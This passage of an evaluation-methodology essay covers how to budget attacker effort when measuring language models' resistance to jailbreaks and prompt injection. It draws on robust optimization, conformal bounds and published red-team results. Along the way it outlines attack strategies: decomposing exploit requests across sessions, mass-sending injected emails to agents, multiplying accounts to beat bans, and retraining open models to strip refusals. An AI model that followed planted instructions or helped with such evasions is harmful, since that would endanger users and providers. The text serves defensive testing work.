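An attacker's effort usually has several parts, such as the hours spent on each of 20 topics, so the limit is a set with a shape as well as a size. Hong and colleagues split the data in two. They use the first part to choose a shape that fits the observations closely, such as an ellipsoid, a flat-sided figure, or a union of several figures if the data form clusters. For each observation in the second part, they calculate how much they would have to scale the shape to contain it. They then use the rule above to choose the size from these scaling factors.

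Because each observation contributes only one number, 59 observations are enough whether there are 20 topics or 2,000. An older method doesn't build a set and instead requires the decision to satisfy the constraint for every past observation. At the same two levels, it needs 181 observations for a decision with five variables and 2,331 for one with 100 variables.

The coverage guarantee holds for any shape of set, though a badly chosen shape makes the set larger than necessary. An evaluator can therefore derive either a per-input cap or a shared budget from the same log. For a cap, the evaluator records the most hours each attacker spent on any one topic, and for a shared budget, each attacker's total hours. Suppose the highest values among the 59 attackers are 9 hours on one topic and 14 hours in total. A cap of 9 hours per topic and a shared budget of 14 hours then each have 95% coverage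 with 95% confidence. This matches the two limits by probability instead of by average allowance, so they can allow very different totals. Over 20 topics, the cap allows 180 hours, nearly 13 times the most that anyone in the log spent.

Applying both limits gives a smaller set, but it could miss up to 10% of attackers, because some may exceed only the cap and others only the budget. Hong and colleagues' method avoids this if the evaluator uses the first part of the data to fix the ratio between the limits. If the budget is set at 1.5 times the cap, each attacker's score is the larger of the most hours they spent on one topic and their total hours divided by 1.5. The highest score in the example is 14/1.5, or about 9.3, so the cap becomes 9.3 hours and the budget stays at 14, again with 95% coverage from 59 attackers.

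The two parts of the data have to stay separate. If an evaluator tries several shapes on the same 59 attackers and keeps the one that gives the tightest limit, the 95% confidence no longer applies, because the choice of shape depended on those attackers.

### Covering the outcomes or satisfying the constraint

Hong and colleagues rely on the fact that if a decision works for every outcome in a set, and the set contains 95% of outcomes, the decision works for at least 95% of outcomes. But a set doesn't have to contain 95% of outcomes to give this guarantee, because the decision may also work for many outcomes outside it. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2013) uses this to build smaller sets, which can ensure that a constraint holds with probability 1 − ε while containing far less than that share of outcomes.

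The van with five crates shows how far apart the two probabilities can be. If every crate is exactly 10% too heavy or too light, all five labels are fully wrong, but the budget set at Γ = 3 allows only three. Coverage is therefore zero, yet the constraint holds in 30 of the 32 possible cases, or 94% of the time.

Bertsimas and colleagues replace coverage with a condition on weighted totals of the uncertain quantities. The value-at-risk of such a total at level ε is the lowest number that the total stays at or below with probability at least 1 − ε. A set protects every linear constraint at that level if and only if, for every choice of weights, the largest total within the set is at least the value-at-risk. The condition is also sufficient for constraints that are concave in the uncertain quantities, which roughly means that the harm from further deviations never accelerates.

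An evaluator who counts broken inputs can't use the smaller sets and should ask for coverage, because the count isn't concave. If the van's rule were instead that no more than three crates may be a full 10% off, every case in the set at Γ = 3 would obey it, but all 32 real outcomes would break it. A robustness test has the same kind of threshold, because an input doesn't count at all until the effort is enough to break it, and then it counts as a whole failure.

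### From a hypothesis test to a set

The value-at-risk depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows. Bertsimas and colleagues deal with this through a hypothesis test, a procedure that rejects a proposed distribution when the data fit it too badly. All the distributions that the test doesn't reject form its confidence region. If the test wrongly rejects the truth with probability at most α, the region contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α. Their method then has three steps:

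1. Choose a test and find its confidence region.
2. For every choice of weights, find an upper bound on the value-at-risk over all distributions in the region.
3. Take the set whose largest weighted total equals that bound for every choice of weights.

With probability at least 1 − α over the data, any decision that works for the whole set satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − ε.

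Suppose attackers spend 1, 5 or 20 hours, and a log of 100 attackers has 70 who spent 1 hour, 25 who spent 5 and 5 who spent 20. Pearson's χ² test compares these counts with the counts expected under a proposed distribution. The set contains every weighted average of 1, 5 and 20 hours in which no value's weight exceeds its share of attackers divided by ε, where the shares can be any that the test doesn't reject. The adversary behind the conditional value-at-risk reweights values under the same cap, but with fixed shares.

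With ε at 10%, the logged shares would allow half the weight on 20 hours and half on 5, for an average of 12.5 hours. But a test on 100 attackers with α at 5% can't rule out that 13.3% of all attackers spend 20 hours, so all the weight may go on 20 hours, which would raise the average to 20.

| Attackers in the log | Highest share of 20-hour attackers not rejected | Upper end of the set |
|---|---|---|
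| 100 | 13.3% | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 7.0% | 15.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 5.6% | 13.3 hours |
| Unlimited | 5% | 12.5 hours |

With little data, the set covers the full range up to 20 hours, and it shrinks as the log grows. The method is a poor choice for a single quantity, because 95% of the logged attackers spent 5 hours or less. Here Bertsimas and colleagues replace the value-at-risk with the conditional value-at-risk, which is never lower and is much easier to optimize. The method is more useful for constraints that add up many quantities.

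The shape of the set depends on the test. Pearson's test gives a curved set. If the quantities vary independently, an analyst can test each one with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the observed distribution lies from a proposed one. The resulting set has mostly flat sides. If the analyst has only separate records for each quantity and assumes nothing about how they vary together, the set is a box.

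A provider may know from its attack logs how much effort went into each prompt but not which prompts came from the same person, for instance because attackers use several accounts. Such logs can support a per-input cap but not a tighter shared budget, because that requires knowing one attacker's total effort.

The order of the steps matters, as it does with Hong and colleagues' shapes. The basic guarantee holds only if the analyst chooses ε before seeing the data. Bertsimas and colleagues need a stronger version of the guarantee for an analyst who adjusts ε afterwards.

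### Budget sets fitted to a list of scenarios

Bertsimas and Sim's budget set needs a nominal value and a maximum deviation for each coefficient, plus Γ. Analysts have often treated these as given. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng, 2026) fits all three to a list of past observations. It does so because choosing the best route or selection of items against an arbitrary list of scenarios is usually computationally hard, whereas a budget set keeps the problem tractable if it is tractable without uncertainty.

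They measure the fit with two scaling factors. The factor α is how much one must inflate the observed scenarios so that every point in the budget set is no worse, in every coefficient, than some average of the inflated scenarios. The factor β is how much one must inflate the budget set so that every observed scenario is no worse than some point in the inflated set. For the decision that is best against the budget set, the worst-case cost over the observed scenarios is then at most αβ times the lowest achievable. In one of their illustrations, α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, so this cost is at most 1.56 times the lowest achievable.

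In a small example with two roads, the travel times were 3 hours and 1 hour on the first day, 1 and 3 on the second, and 3 and 3 on the third. The budget set assumes that each road needs at least 1 hour and may need up to 2 more, with Γ = 1. This set contains the first two days but not the third. Its closest point to the third day is 2 hours on each road, which must be multiplied by 1.5 to reach 3, so β is 1.5. No point in the set is worse than the third day, so α is 1. A plan made with this set therefore takes at most 1.5 times as long on its worst recorded day as the best possible plan does on its own worst day. Raising Γ to 2 allows both roads to be at their worst together, as they were on the third day, so the set becomes a box and the factor falls to 1.

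Fairbrother and colleagues describe the approach as "purely based on the geometry of data", and its guarantee doesn't involve probability. The factor is the same whether the third day occurred once or a hundred times. The guarantee doesn't cover a fourth day that is worse than the other three, but it also doesn't assume that the days are independent or typical, so it would hold even if an enemy had chosen all of them. An evaluator could use such a set to summarize known attacks, but the factor wouldn't show how likely a new attack is to lie outside the set.

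Finding the best set is difficult. β is easy to compute, but Fairbrother and colleagues prove that computing α is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known. In their experiments, quick approximate methods still produced sets with factors close to the optimum.

### Bounds on the attempts needed to break a prompt

Data can also describe the system under attack. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) study how many answers a model generates to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one, which is the prompt's break cost in attempts. For a new prompt, they want a lower bound that the break cost meets or exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.01, the ideal 90% bound is 11 attempts, whereas the attacker needs 69 attempts for even odds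 of success.

Many test runs end before anything unsafe appears, so the observations are censored, like those in Biroli's data. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt the statistical methods developed to handle it.

The method first trains a model to predict, from the text of a prompt, how many attempts the prompt will withstand. It then corrects the predictions using a separate set of calibration prompts. To check a predicted bound, it uses only the prompts assigned at least that many attempts, and weights each one by the inverse of its chance of being assigned them. If a random half of the prompts get 1,000 attempts and the rest get ten, only the first half can test a bound of 100, and each of those prompts counts twice. The final bounds are the highest whose estimated failure rate stays within the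 permitted 10%.

The evaluator thus divides a shared budget of attempts among the calibration prompts. Giving some prompts only a small chance of a long run creates large weights, which make the estimate erratic. Davidov and colleagues divide the budget to keep the average weight low, and they cap the largest weights.

The guaranteed coverage is lower than the nominal level because the number of calibration prompts is limited. At 95% confidence, with 10,000 calibration prompts and weights of at most 2, a nominal 90% bound has guaranteed coverage of about 84%. If weights can reach 10, guaranteed coverage drops to about 65%. Actual coverage may be much closer to 90%, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

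A large advantage of this method over the forecasts of ASR@N is that attempts on the same prompt needn't be independent. An attacker may rewrite the prompt after each refusal, as long as the calibration runs used the same procedure. The prompts must still be independent draws from one distribution, and the evaluator must fix the number of attempts for each prompt before seeing any answers.

Fixing the numbers in advance is wasteful in a long conversation, because the early turns may already show whether a jailbreak is near. Feldman and Romano's *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026) introduces DAPRO, which allocates the evaluator's budget dynamically in multi-turn conversations and bounds the number of turns to a jailbreak.

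Both kinds of bound concern an average over randomly drawn prompts, so they don't cover prompts that an attacker selects. If 90% of prompts hold out as long as predicted, 100 of every 1,000 may break sooner. An attacker who identifies those prompts can send only them and beat the bound every time.

### Bounds that adjust over time

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) drops the requirement that all the data come from one fixed distribution. Its method predicts an upper limit on the number of steps an AI agent will need for each task in a stream. It raises later limits when a task exceeds its limit and lowers them when a task stays within it. The evaluator follows only some tasks to the end and again gives those more weight. In tests on programming, document search and instruction following, coverage stayed close to the 90% target.

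The same procedure could track attackers' effort, and it would respond if they became more persistent, but only after the fact. An average coverage of 90% over 1,000 attacks allows 100 misses, which could all come in a row after someone invents a new technique. The formal guarantee also has a wide margin. After 1,000 tasks, the allowance for chance alone is about 8 percentage points if the evaluator follows every task as far as its predicted limit, and about 25 points if some tasks have only a one-in-ten chance of being followed that far. Maor Lotan and colleagues add that the result depends on a reliable judge of success and is not a complete certificate of safety.

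### When deviations share a cause

Bertsimas and Sim's budget Γ of 24.3 for 100 uncertain coefficients keeps the probability of a violation below 1% if the deviations are independent. Suppose each coefficient always deviates by its maximum, which raises or lowers the total by 1 with equal probability. The constraint fails if the increases outnumber the decreases by more than 24.3. Failure becomes much more likely if groups of coefficients rise or fall together.

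| Independent signs | Coefficients that share each sign | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 10 | 17% |
| 1 | 100 | 50% |

When all 100 coefficients move in the same direction, the total is either 100 too high or 100 too low, and the constraint fails half the time. Looking at the coefficients one by one wouldn't reveal the problem, because each still goes up half the time and down half the time. If an adversary picks the direction, the constraint fails every time.

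A universal jailbreak is a shared cause of this kind. An evaluator who treats failures on 100 prompts as independent will greatly underestimate the chance that most of them happen together.

Hong and colleagues' method handles this failure better. Each observation is a complete record of all the coefficients, so if they have always had the same sign, the data will show it. The method can't account for a connection that first appears when somebody exploits it. It also requires independence between observations. If the 59 attackers in the log used only ten different tools, and everyone with the same tool spent the same time, the log amounts to ten observations. The chance that at least one reaches the 95th percentile is then 40%, not 95%.

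### When future attackers differ from past ones

A coverage guarantee carries over to future attackers only if they come from the same population as those in the log. Suppose a limit covers exactly 95% of the old population. If a new group grows to a fifth of all attackers, and half of its members exceed the limit, coverage falls to 86%. More data from before the change would only make the provider more confident in the old 95% figure.

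The log may also misrepresent the attackers active when it was recorded. It includes only those the provider noticed, and the most capable may be the best at avoiding detection. And it records only the resources they used, which may be less than they had. Someone who has 40 hours available but succeeds after two appears in the log as a two-hour attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break a later one. A limit based on the first system's log would have been far too low for the second, even if the same people had attacked both.

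A provider might treat these successes like medical trials that end early, since the attacker was willing to continue for at least as long as the log shows. The standard correction assumes that, among attackers with the same known characteristics, when observation stops is unrelated to how long the attacker would have continued. Davidov and colleagues can ensure this in their tests because they decide when to stop. In an attack log, success ends the observation, and skilled attackers probably succeed sooner and are more patient, so the corrected estimate of the limit would still be too low.

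Publishing the limit may also change attackers' behaviour. If a provider announces that its system withstands 41 hours of work, some attackers will give up and others will plan for 50. If one in ten of those who would have stayed within the limit now goes beyond it, coverage falls from 95% to 85.5%. Coverage could also rise, if the announcement mostly discourages people. Evaluators can't tell which will happen from a log that predates the announcement, because the attackers in it weren't responding to a published limit.

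### Estimating resources and assuming the worst about choices

One reply to these objections is that the provider can use the log only to estimate attackers' resources, such as their hours, money or accounts. The provider does not predict how attackers will use these resources, and requires the system to withstand every possible use. If 95% of attackers have at most 41 hours, and nothing anyone can do in 41 hours breaks the system, at least 95% of attackers will fail.

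This removes the problem of the shared sign. Γ can be set to the number of coefficients an attacker can alter or chosen from a probability bound, and only the probability bound requires independent deviations. If an attacker can alter at most 24 of 100 coefficients and the rest stay nominal, a solution with Γ = 24 never fails, even when all 24 alterations push the same way, because the protection function already assumes that they do. The 50% failure rate arises when all 100 coefficients can deviate and the analyst chose a Γ of 24.3 because independent deviations would mostly cancel out. A Γ chosen that way doesn't protect against an attacker who picks the deviations deliberately.

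The division is sensible, and attackers' resources probably change more slowly than their tactics. An attacker can write a new prompt in an afternoon but can't as easily double their savings. But several steps in the argument are unproved.

Logs may not measure attackers' resources, because successful attackers stop before using all the resources they have. Even if the count of hours is accurate, a better tool could let an attacker do in one hour what used to take ten. The provider would then have to re-estimate what an attacker can achieve in 41 hours, although the distribution of hours hasn't changed.

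Attackers can also combine their resources. If 100 people with 41 hours each share their results, they can search for a total of 4,100 hours, much longer than any individual entry in the log. A guarantee about the next individual attacker doesn't cover a group that works together this way.

The worst case is even harder to establish. For a linear constraint, an analyst can calculate the greatest harm within a set exactly. For a language model, the only evidence that no attack within 41 hours breaks the system is that the attacks tried so far have failed. The log of past attackers doesn't add to that evidence.

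Finally, the 5% of attackers outside the limit are by construction those with the most resources, and they may be the ones who can do the most harm if they succeed. A coverage guarantee doesn't account for this because it weights all attackers equally.

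## Choosing limits that match a deployment

Records of past attacks can help set the size of a limit, but not whether it should apply to each input or be shared across inputs. That choice depends on what would stop an attacker in the deployment and on how much each further success is worth to them.

### When a per-input cap is right

The case for a per-input cap rests on three premises:

1. Something in the deployment stops an attack once the effort on a single input passes a certain level.
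2. Effort saved on one input doesn't raise that level for another.
3. The attacker can't escape the limit by trying the same input elsewhere.

A limit on visible alteration can satisfy all three. If a person looks at every picture and discards those that seem distorted, leaving the first picture almost unaltered doesn't let the attacker distort the second one more.

Rate limits and account bans fit a per-prompt limit less well. VentureBeat advises companies that build on AI models to apply rate limits per user and per session, which count calls by account or conversation, not by prompt. A service that locks an account after ten refusals counts refusals across all prompts, so each account has a shared budget of ten failures. This equals a cap of ten per prompt only if the attacker opens exactly one account for each prompt. An attacker with 50 accounts can fail 500 times on the same prompt.

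A ban effectively charges the attacker for each refusal. If a new account costs $5 and the service locks it after ten refusals, each refusal costs 50 cents. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each attempt is refused 99 times on average before it succeeds, which costs about $50. The attacker is then limited by how much money they have, and they can spend it on any prompt.

The provider can make account limits more effective by making accounts harder to replace. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organizations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. An organization that loses such access can't simply sign up again under another name, so limiting its account comes close to limiting the attacker. Account limits can't be applied to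 a downloadable model, because attackers can run it without an account.

### When one success is enough

Some attackers need only one success and can choose which input to attack. Once one input breaks, the system's resistance on the others doesn't matter. The evaluator should therefore let the adversary use its whole budget on a single input, and report the smallest budget needed to break at least one input.

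Evaluators can compare systems that all eventually fail by reporting the effort up to the first success. A system that fails after ten hours of work is safer than one that fails after ten minutes. A yes-or-no result misses this difference. VentureBeat reports that all 22 models in a challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan broke under a total of 1.8 million attacks, so a yes-or-no result can't rank them. A common objection is that comparison is pointless because a sufficiently determined adversary breaks everything, but this applies to unlimited budgets, not to letting an adversary concentrate a limited one.

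The smallest budget that breaks a system anywhere in a test depends on a single input and tends to fall as the test grows. If a system is very easy to break on one prompt in 200, a random test of 100 prompts includes none of these prompts about 61% of the time, while a test of 1,000 almost always includes at least one. The same system therefore tends to look worse on the larger test. Evaluators should compare systems on the same inputs and report the budgets needed to break several of the weakest inputs.

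A single success is also enough for an attacker less often than it seems. An agent that sends a company's money to a thief does the damage in one step, but a weapons project needs many correct answers, so the safety case described earlier measures the time spent on a whole set of requests.

### When harm grows with volume

Fraud seems a natural fit for a shared budget, because each success adds roughly the same harm and the attacker can move money from one target to another. But two features of fraud can change how the adversary uses the budget.

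A fraudster can reuse a prompt that works, but a robustness test counts each broken prompt only once. Suppose each fraudulent email costs the attacker $1 with one of system X's three prompts, $20 with either of the other two, and $5 with any of system Y's three prompts. With $15, the attacker can break one prompt on X and all three on Y, so X looks safer. But by reusing the cheapest prompt, the attacker can get 15 emails from X and only three from Y. Counting each prompt once makes sense when each stands for a separate victim, but not when one prompt can produce any number of harmful outputs.

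Second, fraudsters can use the proceeds of successful attacks to fund new ones. An attacker who earns $2 per success and can reinvest it will attack every target that costs less than $2 and none that costs more, so the earnings act as a per-input cap. Which system is safer against fraud therefore depends on how the attacker is financed. If the break costs for systems A and B in the earlier ten-input comparison are in dollars, B is safer against an attacker who earns $2 per success, as it was under the cap of 2, while A is safer against one with a fixed $20 and no income, as it was under the total budget of 20.

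### Three deployments

The provider of a **public chatbot** sees every call and can refuse or slow down requests and ban accounts. Attackers are limited mainly by their time and by how many accounts they can get and keep. A shared budget for the whole campaign, with a smaller limit on each account, fits this case best.

A limit has to apply to each person rather than each conversation, because a per-conversation cap would miss attacks that no single conversation contains. A test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows this. The company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known software exploits. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, each time with a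 weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone, so the test is poor evidence that Fable 5.1 adds danger.

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra now handle context across conversations better and treat accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk more strictly. A test that sends every prompt from a new account doesn't measure how much these changes help. Anthropic's automated attacker for cybersecurity tasks gets 400 calls, learns which ones the safeguards blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation. To test account bans as well, an evaluator would have to carry the account's record over from one task to the next.

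An attacker targeting an **agent that reads untrusted web pages** usually has no account to lose. They plant an instruction and get one attempt each time an agent reads it, often without learning whether it worked. Somebody may notice repeated attempts on the same victim, but the attacker can target many victims. As Anthropic points out, the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that follows it. A suitable limit therefore allows few attempts per victim but a large number of victims.

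Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. An attacker who targets 1,000 inboxes will hijack one agent on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of hijacking at least one is 63%. If instead one email in 1,000 works on every agent and the rest work on none, an attacker who picks one at random and sends it to every inbox has a 0.1% chance of hijacking all 1,000 agents and otherwise hijacks none. An attacker who can test emails beforehand will find the one that works before sending it.

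Anthropic calls its own adaptive tests "deliberately permissive" because the attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk being detected when they make repeated attempts. This argument is persuasive for a company's private system, but less so for a product that anyone can subscribe to, since attackers can rehearse on their own subscription without alerting the victim. A test that better matches such a product would give the attacker a large shared budget for rehearsal, then one or a few attempts on each of a set of new scenarios.

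Anthropic's browser test comes fairly close to matching a deployment. Attackers developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on newer models, with ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Fable 5.1 failed at least once in ten environments without extra safeguards, and in none with them. The test would be harder if attackers developed their attacks against the newer model itself.

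An attacker can run a **downloadable model** without going through a provider, so no one enforces a cap on attempts per prompt, and the attacker is limited by computation and skill. A shared budget in computation or money fits this case, provided it also covers retraining the model to stop refusing. Retraining, like developing a universal jailbreak, takes a fixed amount of the budget however many prompts the attacker then tries, but the attacker never has to repeat it because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

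The objection about unlimited adversaries is strongest for downloadable models. If nearly every attacker has the resources to retrain a model to remove its refusals, all downloadable models fail, and evaluators can no longer use refusals to distinguish between them. They can still compare how much help each model gives once its refusals are gone.

### What developers and official evaluators publish

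Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 gives attack success rates after 1, 10 and 15 attempts on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, a fixed collection of attacks from public competitions. The rates were 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, and 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% for Opus 5. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the same benchmark. Anthropic has since added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and external testers now have to keep its blocking classifiers on. The rate more than doubled with the same model and number of attempts.

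The card also reports two tests with adaptive attackers on 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts per scenario. It gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The figures below are for models that reason before answering and run without the additional filter against prompt injection.

| Model | Earlier attacker, attempts | Earlier attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios |
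|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 | 56.87% | 38 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 | 86.87% | 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 | 90.93% | 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 | 19.47% | 36 |

Under the same limit, Opus 5 is safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less safe against the stronger one. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's classifiers route many requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the earlier test and about 64% in the stronger one. In both tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through Opus 4.8. The scenario counts in the last column barely differ between models, which is the ceiling effect that worries critics of unlimited adversaries.

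OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are success rates per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026, about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated red-teamer succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate was 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that an agent reads.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. If these are rates per attempt, they don't show how often an attacker would succeed within ten attempts. Astra's failure rate would stay at 8.5% if the same requests always succeed, and would rise to 59% if every request has the same chance of succeeding on each attempt. For Sol, the range is 41% to 99.5%. The ranges overlap, so the two percentages don't show which model is safer against someone who tries ten times.

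*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) focuses on adaptive attackers and describes a set of adaptive attacks that runs continuously against past, current and future versions of the model. Google DeepMind (2025) found that simple defences did well against basic attacks that don't adapt, which is weak evidence of how they would do against attackers who do. Google (2025) says its layered defences are meant to push attackers towards methods that are easier to identify or need more resources. Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro estimates the cost of each step of a major cyberattack and how far AI could lower it. These estimates concern the model's capabilities, but the same unit would suit a shared budget in a robustness test.

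Official evaluators also measure attacker effort in different units. CAISI reported success rates for one attempt and for 25 in its technical blog on hijacked agents, while the UK AI Security Institute reported hours of expert work in its trends report. Both bodies helped Gray Swan create its benchmark, so developers have a common set of attacks, but neither publication sets a common budget or specifies how an attacker may distribute it.

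### Curves instead of single rates

The full report proposed earlier for systems A and B consists of two curves, one over per-input caps and one over shared budgets. Even a few points on a curve are informative. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, the rates after 10 and 100 attempts would be 38% and 99%. The much lower reported rate at 100 attempts suggests that some cases are much harder to break than others, which the single-attempt rate alone can't show.

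Records of 200 attempts per scenario also give the attack success rate at every lower cap, so plotting the whole curve takes little more work than measuring its last point. If attempts are independent, the evaluator can also use these records to simulate an attacker who pools attempts across scenarios. If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, the evaluator needs separate runs at several budgets, because an attacker with only ten attempts may use them differently from one making the first ten of 200.

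The main benefit is that a developer can no longer report only the most flattering point. Otherwise, in the example of systems A and B, A's developer could report results for a total budget of 20, B's developer could report results for a cap of 2, and each could truthfully claim to have the safer system.

Developers could still make their results look better by ending the curve just before a sharp rise, choosing a weak attacker, or selecting a favourable setting. According to VentureBeat, attackers usually broke Claude Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts in a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. Results also depend on what counts as an attempt. Conley and Chang (2026), of Cisco, tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and the models' rankings differed between the two kinds of test.

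A developer can limit this freedom by committing to the attacker, the unit and the largest budget before seeing any results, and by testing well beyond the expected attacker's budget. An outside tester that applies the same budgets to every developer's models would limit it further. The curves may still cross, in which case the reader has to decide which attacker matters, but the developer won't have made that decision without disclosing it.

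### What a reader needs to recompute a ranking

Anthropic's computer-use test results are detailed enough to try this. An adaptive attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded twice against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, and five times against Opus 5, all in one scenario. If we treat the order of the attempts as random, the formula for recorded attempts gives the expected share of broken scenarios at any cap up to 200 attempts.

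| Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.18% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| 200 | 14.3% | 7.1% |

Fable 5.1 looks safer up to 96 attempts, and Opus 5 looks safer beyond that. Although Opus 5 has fewer broken scenarios, an attacker who already knows the weakest scenario and can concentrate on it would need only about 40 attempts on average against Opus 5, where 2.5% of attempts on it succeed, compared with about 200 against Fable 5.1. Anthropic rightly treats the difference between the models as noise because there were so few successes. The calculation would be just as easy for a test with hundreds of successes if developers published the counts for each scenario.

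To let a reader do this in general, a report has to disclose:

- the result of every attempt on every input, in order, including inputs that never broke;
- the unit of effort, and whether it covers preparation, blocked calls and calls to the attacker's own model;
- what the attacker could practise on, whether it learned from failures, and whether it stopped after a success;
- the judge and its error rates;
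- which system answered, with its settings and safeguards.

Settings can go wrong without anyone noticing. Gray Swan found that tests labelled "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier cards had let the Claude 5 models reason, because a default had changed.

Developers who worry that such records would show attackers where to aim can leave out the prompts and avoid naming the weak ones. When the effort spent on each input is separate, a sorted list of the effort needed to break each one is enough to recompute the ranking under any cap or shared budget. Adding a broad category for each input would let readers apply their own harm weights, but it would also reveal roughly where a system is weak. For universal jailbreaks, developers also have to report which attack broke which inputs and how much effort went into developing each attack, because that effort covers many prompts at once.
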